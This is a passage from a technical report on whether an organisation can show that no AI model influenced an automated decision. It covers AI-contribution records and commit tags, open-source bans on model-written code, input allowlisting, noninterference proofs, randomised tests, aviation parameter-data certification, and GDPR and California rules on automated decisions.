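The comparison can't show who wrote the source because every rebuild starts from it. If a programmer types gate.py and a model generates the same text character for character, both versions produce packages with the same hash. Similarly, if the manager and the model both choose 200 and 500 and save them in the same format, the two copies of limits.json have the same hash, because a hash depends only on a file's contents.

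### Formats for recording AI contributions

Some newer formats record the use of AI directly. In January 2026, the company behind the Cursor code editor published *Agent Trace*, a draft specification for such records. Each record lists files, the AI agent conversations that contributed to each one, and the lines each conversation produced. It classifies the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can name the model. To find the origin of a line, a reader looks up the revision that last changed it, then searches that revision's record for a range of lines that includes it.

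Cursor says the format is not meant to track legal ownership, trace the data that trained a model, judge code quality or require a particular interface. Because the format does not trace training data, a complete record could identify the classifier behind a line of code but not show that a language model wrote the classifier's training examples.

Other omissions matter more for a claim that no model was involved. Cursor leaves storage to each tool, and the format has no field for a signature. The hash in the format's examples, murmur3, is a fast checksum that doesn't protect against deliberate forgery. A record also doesn't have to cover every line. The shortest valid example covers lines 1 to 50 of a file and would not show the origin of any later lines. If an agent writes a script that writes code, Cursor wants the code attributed to the agent, but each tool has to work out how to detect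 this.

A commit tag, a line at the end of the message that accompanies a change, is simpler. QEMU's *code-provenance* (2026), a proposal for the emulator QEMU, gives the example "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6". Spinellis's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) suggests a longer set of tags for the tool, the model, the prompts and the kind of help, and lets contributors omit any that don't apply or that they can't fill in.

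Spinellis gives good reasons for keeping such records. They can help a team find the cause of a fault long after someone wrote the code, and they can guide reviewers, because people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. These uses need the tags to be right most of the time, but they don't need a tag for every use of a model. Sjors (2025), in *doc*, suggested an "Assisted-by" line for Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, and acknowledged that anyone who wanted to hide their use of a model could edit the message.

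### What a missing tag means

*Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) defines three tags for commits in Git, a widely used version-control system: "Acted-By" for the responsible person or organisation, "Executed-By" for a bot and "Drafted-With" for an AI model. The person or organisation can also sign. The document is an Internet-Draft from August 2026, an individual's proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force hosts but has not endorsed.

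According to Morrison, a valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain key vouched for a certain set of files when signing. It doesn't show that the signer wrote or reviewed them, or whether any tool took part. A commit without a Drafted-With tag is therefore "not evidence that no delegate or instrument was involved". A committer can leave the tag out on purpose, and only evidence from outside the protocol could reveal this. Conversely, anyone can add a model's name to a commit they wrote by hand.

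The signature doesn't even protect the tags. Morrison has it cover the files but not the commit message, which contains the tags, so that the signature stays valid when programmers reorganise a project's history. If somebody deletes the Drafted-With line after signing, the signature still verifies.

Within one project, a missing tag can mean different things at different times. According to *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA*, the Linux kernel's documentation had asked since January 2026 for an "Assisted-by" tag on changes made with advanced coding tools. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported that the kernel's maintainers decided on 8 October to drop the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) described this as a proposal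 a week later, so the exact date of the change is unclear.

The maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they want this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent record of changes. LPAR objects that it will then be hard to tell whether a defect came from generated code. An untagged kernel commit from 2025 is older than the rule. One from June 2026 either involved no tool covered by the rule or broke it, and the lack of a tag on one from December 2026 is not evidence either way about AI use.

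Some projects may not want tags at all. *Human Responsible* (2026), a template from AI Contribution Policies that projects can adopt, forbids notes about AI tools but lets contributors use whatever they like on their own machines. In a project that follows the template, every commit lacks a tag, whether or not the contributor used AI.

### Bans as a negative guarantee

A project can also forbid model-written code. If everyone obeyed, the absence of a tag would no longer matter.

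The NetBSD operating system project adopted such a rule in May 2024. *misc/58260* records the wording, under which code from a large language model is "presumed to be tainted code" and needs written approval from the project's core team. This use of "tainted" is unrelated to taint tracking. The rule extends an older one about licences, which tells developers who commit someone else's code to ask its authors whether they copied any of it. Their answer is therefore the evidence that the code is untainted.

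QEMU, which lets one computer run software made for another, banned AI-generated contributions in June 2025. QEMU's *Code provenance* explains that contributors must certify their right to submit code, and the project didn't see how anyone could do that for a model's output, whose copyright status was unsettled. QEMU would decline any contribution it knew or suspected AI had produced. The project can catch careless contributors this way, but it can't establish that the code it accepts is free of model output.

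Under the ban, contributors could still use AI to research algorithms, analyse code or find bugs, provided that the output did not go into the contribution. In September 2025, Bonzini moved this exception to the top of the policy in *docs/code-provenance* and clarified that the policy covered generated content, not the tools that generate it. A contributor could therefore ask a model to find a bug, read its explanation and write the fix by hand. The fix would comply with the ban even though it might not have been written without the model.

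Both projects were worried about licences, so this exception made sense. A model's explanation of a bug doesn't put copied code into QEMU, although it may influence what QEMU does. If a person copies code from a competitor's product, the licence problem is serious, but no model is involved. A ban can therefore fully serve its licensing purpose without showing that no model had any influence.

In *docs*, the patches that introduced QEMU's ban, the proposer suggested that the project might reconsider in a few years. Eleven months later, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed relaxing the ban, arguing that it had become harder to justify as the tools improved and that projects which accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. The proposal would allow AI to help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Other uses would need a maintainer's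 agreement in advance.

One maintainer, Peter Maydell, objected to that last provision. He argued that if the aim was to limit the damage in case QEMU ever had to remove tainted code, the project as a whole should enforce the restriction rather than leave the decision to individual maintainers. He was also uneasy about generated documentation, because documentation ought to record what the programmers intended, and a model can't supply that by working backwards from the code.

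Bonzini also proposed a tag, "AI-used-for", to tell reviewers whether AI had helped with code, tests, documentation or research. Unlike the old ban, it would also cover research. But contributors would not use it for "background" help such as autocomplete, so an untagged commit could follow every rule and still contain lines that a model had completed.

QEMU relaxed the ban in December 2026. According to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), the project now accepts limited AI-generated changes if contributors mark them with "AI-used-for" tags and take responsibility for them. QEMU postponed a decision on large changes because its developers disagreed. People must still write their own messages to maintainers, but they may use AI to correct the grammar.

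Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, had ended its own total ban on AI-generated code a few weeks earlier. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that the project now aims to reduce AI-generated contributions and allows exceptions. By contrast, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS in autumn 2026.

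When a project relaxes a ban, its older releases don't change, but an auditor has to check which policy applied to each one. Even for releases made under a ban, the guarantee depends on what contributors said about their own work.

### Listing every input and refusing the rest

One true record is enough to show that a model took part. To show that none did, the record has to account for everything that went into the decision. Let I be the set of inputs that actually reached the decision, L the set of inputs on the record, and M the set of all model-derived things. The shop wants to show that I and M have nothing in common. That follows from two facts:

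I ⊆ L and L ∩ M = ∅.

The first claim is that the list is complete, and the second is that nothing on it comes from a model. Tags and traces are relevant only to the second. The shop can make the first claim true by refusing every input that isn't on the list.

For the refund gate, this could work as follows:

1. The shop runs the gate in an isolated environment, and a small launcher program controls which files enter it.
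2. A signed list gives the hash of every permitted file: gate.py, limits.json, the customer tiers in tiers.csv, the Python interpreter and its libraries.
3. The launcher copies each file, computes the hash of the copy and gives the gate only copies that match the list. It hashes the copy because another program could change the original between the check and the moment the gate reads it.
4. For each hash, the list points to a record of how the file came about. That record gives the hashes of its own inputs, and so on back.

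Parts of this are already routine. Nix, a tool for building software packages, can run each build in a sandbox that contains only its declared inputs, and it rejects a download that doesn't match a hash fixed in advance.

If the weekly job were still running and changed any of the limits, the new limits.json would have a different hash and the launcher would refuse to start the gate. The model could no longer change a limit unnoticed, because somebody would have to add the new file to the list and record where it came from before the gate could start.

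Tracing the records can also reveal a wrong label, such as the model-free label on tiers.csv that the information-flow checker accepted. The file needs a record of its origin, which can be traced to the job that assigns the tiers and from there to the fraud model. To keep the model out of the decision, the shop would have to assign tiers another way, such as by how much each customer has spent.

The refund requests can't be on the list, because nobody knows them in advance. The shop can require a fixed form with only a customer number and an amount, and accept requests through one channel. But it can't tell whether a customer's own AI assistant suggested the amount. A claim about the shop's models should therefore treat the amount as given.

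Even with all this in place, each chain of records ends somewhere.

| Input | Best available record | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| limits.json | The manager's signature and a kernel record of an editing session without network traffic | The manager's word that no model suggested the numbers |
| tiers.csv | Hashes of the purchase records and of the script that processed them | The word of the script's programmer |
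| gate.py | A signed commit that a second person reviewed | The word of the gate's programmer |
| Python interpreter | Matching rebuilds from published source | The word of hundreds of contributors |

The list is itself an input, so whoever signs it must be added to the table. The shop also has to trust the launcher and the kernel that did the recording.

Signatures help at these end points because they attach a name to each claim. If the manager copied the limits from a chatbot, the shop knows who made the false statement. Morrison calls this accountability and distinguishes it from verification. Accountability may deter people from lying, but it can't expose an honest mistake. A manager who half remembers a figure from a model's report last month may sincerely say that no model was involved.

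### Sources older than capable models

For some inputs, the date of an archived copy can serve as evidence in place of a person's statement. If an archive held a source file before language models could write useful code, no language model wrote that file. Such an archive would cover much of the Python interpreter without anyone having to ask its contributors whether they used a model.

The date needs independent evidence, because a programmer can set the date on a Git commit to anything. Better evidence would be a copy in a public archive, a release that many people downloaded at the time, or a timestamping service's signature on the file's hash. The cut-off is also debatable, because some editors had offered autocomplete based on learned models since 2018, before GitHub previewed its Copilot coding assistant in June 2021. An early cut-off also does little to rule out older kinds of learned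 model, such as the classifiers that filtered spam in the 1990s.

Old source code still has to be compiled, and a recent compiler may contain code written by a model. In 2023, the GNU Guix project showed how to build its software from source starting from a single 357-byte program, which a person can check by hand. An organization could do the same using only old versions of each compiler, but this would take a lot of specialist work.

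The larger problem is security. Python 3.8 came out in October 2019 and stopped receiving security fixes in October 2024. If the shop ran the gate on the original release, it would miss every later fix. It could write the fixes by hand, but then it would again depend on a programmer's word. Old software might be acceptable for a gate that reads a few files and has no network access, because attackers have few ways to reach it, but it would not be acceptable for the shop's website.

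Refund limits go out of date faster than source code, because prices and methods of fraud change. If the shop used old tables of limits anyway, a person would have to choose among them, because a model that chose among permitted limits would still influence refunds.

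## Can influence be measured by changing the model's output and rerunning the decision?

A provenance record can trace this week's limits to a model, but it can't show which refund decisions would have changed under different limits. To find out, the shop can save everything the gate reads for one request, replace only the model's numbers, run a copy of the gate on the changed inputs and compare the two decisions. The copy should have no connection to the payment service, or a rerun could pay the customer twice.

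For a refund of 150, changing the limit from 200 to 100 reverses the verdict, which proves that the model can influence this refund. If the tester had changed the limit to 160 instead, the gate would have approved the refund both times, which proves only that those two limits give the same verdict on this request.

The comparison works only if nothing else changes between the runs, which is hard to arrange when another part of the system is random. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), researchers replayed a social-deduction game between AI agents with one player's speech reworded and looked for changes in the agents' decisions. The model behind the agents can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, its least random setting, so the researchers also replayed each game day without rewording to measure how much the decisions varied anyway. They reused stored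 model replies up to the first reworded speech so that the replays had the same history until then.

The refund gate has no random parts, so one difference is enough.

### When testing becomes proof

In this example, the validator accepts only 50, 100, 200 or 500 as the limit for each tier. The gate compares the amount with one limit, so its result can change only where the amount crosses one of those four numbers. Twenty runs, one for each combination below, are therefore enough to cover every possible amount.

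| Refund requested | Limit 50 | Limit 100 | Limit 200 | Limit 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Above 50, up to 100 | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| Above 100, up to 200 | refuse | refuse | approve | approve |
| Above 200, up to 500 | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Above 500 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

No file that the validator accepts can change the verdict on a refund of up to 50 or above 500. Between those amounts, the verdict depends on the file. The shop can therefore certify that the model has no influence on verdicts outside that middle range. If 600 of its 1,000 weekly requests are for 50 or less and 10 are for more than 500, the certificate covers 61 percent of them. Permitting fewer values would extend the certificate. For example, if the validator accepted only 100 and 200, the model could affect only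 refunds above 100 and up to 200.

The certificate holds even if a fraud model sets the customer tiers. The tier determines which of the two limits applies, but both limits come from the same list of four. A wrong label on tiers.csv doesn't affect the certificate, although it was enough to invalidate the conclusion of the information-flow proof.

The table assumes that the gate always finds a valid file and a known tier. If the job saved a limit as the text "200" instead of a number, Python would stop with an error, and the customer would get neither verdict. If the gate adds up a month of refunds, the amounts in the table are monthly totals, which a model could still change by filtering the records.

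### Why noninterference needs two runs

Listing every output is impractical when a model can return free text or many numbers at once. A mathematical proof can cover them all, but it has to compare runs with each other rather than check each run separately.

An auditor can check the rule "never approve more than 500" one run at a time, because a single approval of 600 breaks it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls this kind of rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. Checking noninterference requires comparing runs, because whether the gate may approve 150 under a limit of 200 depends on what it does under a limit of 100. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, which is a property of a system's whole set of possible runs.

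Their example of a system with a secret bit shows how checking single runs can miss a model's influence. Adapted to refunds, the system is a gate that may approve, refuse or follow a model's advice, and nothing determines which it does. Both verdicts are possible whatever the model advises, so the gate satisfies a loose form of noninterference that depends only on which verdicts are possible. A programmer then removes the first two options, so the model decides every refund. A run-by-run comparison with the old gate finds nothing wrong, because every run of the new gate could also have happened on the old one.

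If a deterministic gate violates the strict definition, two runs are always enough to show it. Some hyperproperties have no such limit. For example, no fixed number of slow runs can disprove the claim that the average response time over all runs is below one second, because enough fast runs could bring the average down.

### Two copies in one program

When two runs are enough to expose any violation, a verifier can check both at once. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, developed this approach, which joins a program to a renamed copy of itself. For the refund gate, the result is:

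```python
def combined(amount, limit_a, limit_b):
    verdict_a = "approve" if amount <= limit_a else "refuse"
    verdict_b = "approve" if amount <= limit_b else "refuse"
    assert verdict_a == verdict_b
```

The copies share the amount, and only the limits may differ. The last line turns noninterference into an ordinary claim about one program, that this assertion never fails. If the limits can be any numbers from 50 to 500, a verifier will find a counterexample, such as an amount of 150 with limits of 200 and 100. If the amount is at most 50, both copies approve, because neither limit is less than 50. This proves the claim for every limit in the range without testing any of them.

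Self-composition can also accept harmless programs that label rules reject. Denning's rule rejects a weekly job that sets the limit to 200 and then, if the model reports high risk, sets it to 200 again. Two copies of that job always finish with the same limit, so a verifier can prove that the model has no effect. But like the theorem for label rules, this form of the check is termination-insensitive, so it misses a model that can prevent the gate from returning a decision.

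The drawback is the extra computation, because the verifier has to analyse two copies and the relations between them. Hardware designers commonly use self-composition to check that secrets can't reach a chip's outputs. According to *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026), a widely used algorithm needs at least 2n steps to prove that two n-bit registers, one in each copy, always match. Tan and colleagues added a one-bit flag that records whether the registers differ, so the algorithm can prove them equal in one step. They also reused each result with the two copies swapped. These changes made proofs up to 49.3 times faster on ten designs, but the designs were components such as a 64-bit multiplier, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier methods don't scale to real-world hardware. The gate's comparison is much simpler than a multiplier, but the Python interpreter that runs it isn't.

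Cedar's analysis can check whether two sets of access rules permit exactly the same requests, and AWS has proved that Cedar's translation of rules into formulas is correct. If a manager's rules and a model's rewrite of them pass this check, the rewrite did not change any access decision. This is weaker than noninterference, which covers everything the model might have produced and not just the rewrite it did produce.

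### Systems that nobody can open

Suppose the shop attaches a model's risk rating to each refund request, then sends both to an outside company that keeps its code secret. The shop can't reset the company's system between runs, so a change in the verdict might come from something other than the rating, such as a new rule that day. Tschantz and colleagues proved that no analysis of such a system can give a certain answer, even when it finds influence, because the system might have produced the same outputs whatever the inputs were. They recommend a randomised experiment instead.

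The shop could submit ten equivalent requests, choose five at random to rate "low", and rate the others "high". If the company approves all five "low" requests and refuses all five "high" ones, either the rating matters or the random choice happened to match verdicts that the company would have given anyway. Only one of the 252 ways to choose five requests from ten would match those verdicts, so the probability of such a coincidence is about 0.4 percent.

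This calculation, called a permutation test, finds the share of possible assignments that would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the company approved four of the "low" requests and one of the "high" ones, 26 of the 252 assignments would produce such a difference. That is about 10 percent, which is too high for most researchers to reject coincidence as the explanation.

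Tschantz and colleagues used the test to find out whether visiting car websites changes the ads that Google shows later. They started ten browsers and randomly chose five to visit car sites while the others stayed idle. All ten then collected ads from a page of the *Times of India*. The researchers counted the ads containing words such as "bmw" or "vehicle" and compared the two groups. They ran the experiment 20 times, and in 18 of them a difference as large as the one they saw had less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance.

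The permutation test suits this setting because it works even if the browsers affect one another, which they apparently did. In a separate experiment, browsers running alone received a wider variety of ads than browsers running alongside seven others. The researchers also applied the more familiar chi-squared test, in a way that treats every ad as independent. When they repeated the car experiment with all ten browsers idle, the chi-squared test gave 12 significant differences, while each version of the permutation test gave one.

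The result also depends on what the researchers count. When they recorded only whether each browser had seen any car ad, the same data gave no significant result in any of the 20 runs. The test can provide evidence of influence but not of its absence, so a shop that finds no difference may have counted the wrong thing.

### A language model in a trading system

Jia and colleagues applied the rerun method to their own trading system, whose rules they could read and change. The system chooses ten stocks by their recent price growth. One language-model analyst reads company news and slightly adjusts the stocks' weights. The other reads market data and news and scores the state of the economy from 0 to 100.

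A rule averages that score with one from a numerical formula, rounds the result to one decimal place, and sets the share of the portfolio to keep in cash:

| Combined score | Cash |
|---|---|
| Below 45 | 20% |
| 45 or more, but below 60 | 10% |
| 60 or more, but below 75 | 5% |
| 75 or more | 0% |

The researchers computed the target portfolio for 119 dates from March to August 2026, once with the analysts and once with ordinary code in their place. The cash level differed on 31 dates, or 26 percent. On 13 March, for instance, the formula gave 42.3, which alone would have set cash at 20 percent. The model gave 48.3, which raised the average to 45.3 and reduced cash to 10 percent.

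Such changes were much more common when the formula's score was near a threshold. On the 66 dates when the score was closest to one, the model changed the cash level 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent on the other 53. The model's score differed from the formula's by 5 points on average. The combined score is the mean of the two, so the model typically moved it by 2.5 points, which is enough to cross a threshold one point away but not one six points away.

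To check that the thresholds were responsible, and not something unusual about those dates, Jia and colleagues moved all three up or down by as much as 7.5 points and recalculated the cash levels. The cases in which the model changed the cash level shifted with the thresholds. Across all the settings, the model changed the cash level in 52 percent of cases when the formula's score was within one point of a threshold, in 7 percent at three to five points, and in none of the 13 cases at eight points or more.

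These rates describe only the replies the model gave, and other replies could have had a larger effect. On 13 March, a model score of 0 would have kept cash at 20 percent, while a score of 100 would have cut it to 5 percent. The model's score counts for half of the average, so it can move the combined score across a 50-point range, and any such range includes a threshold. By the reachability formula, the model could therefore influence the cash level on all 119 dates, although it changed the level on only 31.

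The number of model calls was a poor guide to influence. The news analyst handled about 130 prompts per date and the economic analyst handled one, but the news analyst on its own moved an average of 0.1 percent of the portfolio, compared with 1.8 percent for the economic analyst. Profits would also have been a poor guide. The simulated portfolio's gains were similar with both analysts (55.5 percent) and without them (56.4 percent), even though the cash levels differed on a quarter of the dates.

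All these comparisons are reconstructions. The system traded simulated money during this period, but it used the ordinary code throughout and made no model calls. The researchers collected the model's replies afterwards, mostly on 31 August, and had to substitute another provider's headlines for some they hadn't saved. The prompts also contained an out-of-date calendar of economic announcements. With a corrected calendar and fresh replies, the model changed the cash level on 29 dates instead of 31. The overall rate looks fairly stable, but the two sets of cash levels disagreed on six dates, so the result for any single date is less certain.

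### Influence that reruns miss

The result of a rerun depends on what the tester puts in place of the model's output. Jia and colleagues separately replaced the news analyst with a word list, a neutral score and a smaller language model trained on financial text. The analyst disagreed with the smaller model about whether news was good or bad 29 percent of the time, and with the neutral score 99 percent of the time. All three replacements had a tiny effect on the portfolio, which is more convincing evidence that the analyst had little influence than a single comparison would be.

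A tester who can read the code should choose values on both sides of each threshold. Free text is harder to cover. If the gate refused any refund whose model-written reason contained "chargeback", a tester could try hundreds of ordinary sentences without triggering the refusal.

Rerunning one decision also misses effects that build up over time. In August, Jia and colleagues' system began using a rule that favours stocks it already holds. When they simulated giving more weight to a combined score that includes news sentiment, the choice of stocks changed on nine dates, all after that rule began. The score can't affect which stocks the system selects on the same day, but it affects how much of each it holds, and those holdings affect later selections. A rerun that started each day with the same holdings as the original run would have missed these changes.

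The shop would have the same problem if it lowered a customer's tier after three refusals. It could replay a whole month under different limits, but its records contain only the requests that customers made under the real limits. If a customer's first refund had gone through, they might not have asked again, or might have asked for more.

Influence that enters at design time is even harder to measure by rerunning the decision. A manager who has read the model's fraud report can't decide again as if they hadn't, and randomised experiments measure only the average effect of such advice.

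If a model wrote gate.py, the shop can ask it for ten more versions and run them all on past requests. Some might return an error for a customer without a tier, while others apply the gold limit. That would show that the model's choice of code can affect those customers. Even if all ten agreed, an eleventh might differ. The test also leaves out the changes a reviewer would have made to each version. The shop can't run the test once the provider has withdrawn the model.

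## How do safety certification and law treat influence that arrives as data?

Aircraft makers have long dealt with a problem like the refund gate's, where a data file changes what a program does while the program itself stays the same. Courts have faced a similar problem with credit scores, which one company computes and another acts on. The resulting rules in both fields extend beyond the code that issues the final decision to the data it uses.

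### Parameter files in aircraft software

DO-178C is a 2011 industry standard for developing and checking aircraft software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, though not the only one, to show that software meets its safety rules (FAA, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). Software gets a level based on how much harm its failure could do, and level A is the strictest.

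In DO-178C, a file like limits.json is a parameter data item. *PDI's*, by the training company AFuzion, defines such items as configurable elements outside the executable program that alter its behaviour. DO-178C sets two objectives for them, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022) explains how the objectives differ. The Forum is a user group of the two organisations behind the standard, and its papers are not official policy.

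The first objective is that the file is correct and complete. Each element must have the right value, be consistent with the others and fit the attributes in the software's requirements. The file may not contain anything the requirements don't define. The second objective is that verification covers every element. Level D software has to meet only the first objective.

If limits.json were aircraft data, a reviewer would therefore have to show that 200 is the correct standard limit and 500 the correct gold limit. The validator that accepts any of ten files would not be enough by itself, because it would also accept a standard limit of 100. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) similarly warns that although flight control software typically checks that its settings are valid, a wrong setting within the valid range could still affect safety.

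Some parameter files, like limits.json, get their contents after the program is certified. The Forum gives the example of an engine controller whose pressure sensor needs calibration in the factory. Errors in the sensor can make the engine flame out. Each controller gets its own table of corrections, and the manufacturer can't produce every possible table in advance because there could be thousands. Certification therefore covers the table's size and permitted ranges, and the factory checks the actual values when it tests each unit.

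The file can be filled in later, but if wrong values could affect safety, the software plans must describe how the manufacturer will verify each new file, and the manufacturer needs an approved process for doing so. By the same reasoning, the shop could not verify the first limits.json and then let the weekly job replace it unchecked.

### Tools whose output nobody checks

A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to make and test aircraft software. A tool may need qualification, which means building a case that people can rely on it for a particular job. LDRA, which sells testing tools, sets out the three criteria for sorting them:

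1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the team uses its result to justify skipping other verification or development work.
3. The tool could miss an error, but the team does not use its result to skip other work.

A tool that meets the first criterion doesn't need qualification if somebody independently verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives compilers as an example. A compiler produces the program that runs on the aircraft, but projects usually don't qualify the compiler because they test the compiled program.

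Without that independent check, the amount of work depends on the tool's criterion and the software's level. A tool that writes part of level A software must meet 76 objectives. Most tools only perform checks and fall into the lowest category, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence about the tool's development.

### If a language model wrote the file

Suppose an aircraft regulator had to approve the refund gate. The language model that writes limits.json would meet the first criterion, because its output goes into the product. The Forum for Aeronautical Software addresses this case in a paper about tools in general, which does not mention language models. According to the Forum, a tool that fills a parameter file needs qualification under the first criterion if nobody verifies the file against the two objectives.

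The shop's first option would then be to try to qualify the model, which at level A would mean meeting all 76 objectives. Above the lowest category, the objectives require evidence about how the tool was developed, which a shop that rents a model over the internet is unlikely to have. The shop would also need to do a fresh analysis whenever the provider updated the model.

The other option is to verify the file each week, which is much easier if the requirements define the correct numbers. For example, a requirement might set the standard limit at twice last month's average order, rounded down to the nearest 50, and fix the gold limit at 500. If the average order was 110, twice that is 220, so the standard limit must be 200. A clerk can check that without trusting the model. A program could check it too, but if the shop relied on that program instead of the clerk, it would need to be qualified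 as a verification tool. The same would apply to a second language model that reviewed the first one's numbers.

A looser requirement might accept any pair of limits that keeps expected refunds within a budget. The model would then still determine which of the correct pairs is used. Certification permits this because its purpose is to keep errors out.

These rules also apply when no model is involved. A manager can mistype a limit, so a file typed by hand needs the same verification as one from a model.

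Carmakers use a graded version of the test. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, users first judge whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If so, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or catch such an error. The two answers give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3, and a tool at level 1 needs no qualification. A model that writes limits.json could introduce an error, so it would be at level 1 if the shop had high confidence that its checks would catch a wrong limit, and at level 3 if nobody checked the limits.

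### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether a credit score could be such a decision when a different company approved or refused the loan.

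*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and the court that heard her appeal referred the question to the CJEU.

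The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument, which resembles a team's claim that no model is in the decision path because the model runs in another program. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, automated processing and a significant effect, and the court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court had found that an inadequate score led a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

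The judges also worried that Article 22 could be circumvented. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation. OQ would then have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the information, and the lender generally could not explain the score because it lacked that information.

An agency in SCHUFA's position may now produce such scores only under one of Article 22's exceptions. The automated decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency must comply, not just the lender.

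Whether the SCHUFA ruling covers another score depends on how people use it. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of the factual finding that banks' refusals were nearly automatic. The same score might not count if a lender gave it little weight. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner quickly drew the parallel with AI, observing that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for decisions.

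For the shop, the ruling matters more for tiers.csv than for limits.json. A fraud score that puts a customer in a lower tier evaluates that customer, much as SCHUFA's score evaluated OQ. If an outside company supplied the scores and the shop followed them closely, that company might be making an automated decision. A general limit of 200 doesn't evaluate any individual customer. The gate that applies the limit is fully automated whoever chose the number, so whether a model wrote limits.json probably makes little difference under Article 22. Refusing a small refund also may not affect a customer seriously enough for the article to apply.

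### Changes since the judgment

Later cases have mostly made Article 22 more demanding. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a February 2025 CJEU ruling (C-203/22) that requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company claiming a trade secret must submit the claim to the relevant authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

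In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros for deactivating drivers automatically without adequate human review. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), its systems could suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal. A rule that suspends anyone whose rating falls below a fixed number needs no learned model, so a company could prove that no learned model influences its decisions and still break Article 22.

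A decision can still fall under the article when a person is involved. European regulators' guidelines, which Rijo quotes, require that involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so they would be a poor example of meaningful review.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a compromise draft from April 2026 kept the prohibition but would make the contract exception easier to use, because a company would not have to show that only an automated system could have made the decision.

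The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks on a final text were still ahead, so the amendment was not yet law. Britain has already gone further. Since February 2026, it has allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, except those involving sensitive data such as health records.

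### California's test of human involvement

California gave final approval to its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that use the technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Substantially replacing it means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

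An earlier draft of California's definition also covered systems whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. Without that wording, the Californian test can give a different result from the SCHUFA judgment. Suppose a trained loan officer reviews every application properly and can ignore the credit score, but still refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. The lender would probably fall outside California's definition because the officer is involved. In the EU, the company that produced the score might still be covered because the lender draws strongly on the score.

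California's rules apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. An ordinary refund is probably not among them.

### One system, three results

Selling on credit would bring the shop closer to falling under both sets of legal rules, since the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. Suppose the shop builds a second gate that refuses any purchase that would take the customer over a credit limit. The table compares four versions of the process. The first column of answers applies the aviation test by analogy, and the last applies noninterference, the property that no change in the model's output can change the decision.

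| How the shop decides | Does unverified output enter? | Is Article 22 likely to apply? | Could a model's output change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model picks one of several acceptable limits, a person verifies it and the gate applies it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A manager sets the limit without a model, a second person verifies it and the gate applies it | No | Yes | No |
| The same, but a model adds an unchecked comment to the file, which the gate ignores | Yes | Yes | No |
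| A clerk weighs an unchecked model score with other evidence and often overrides it | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

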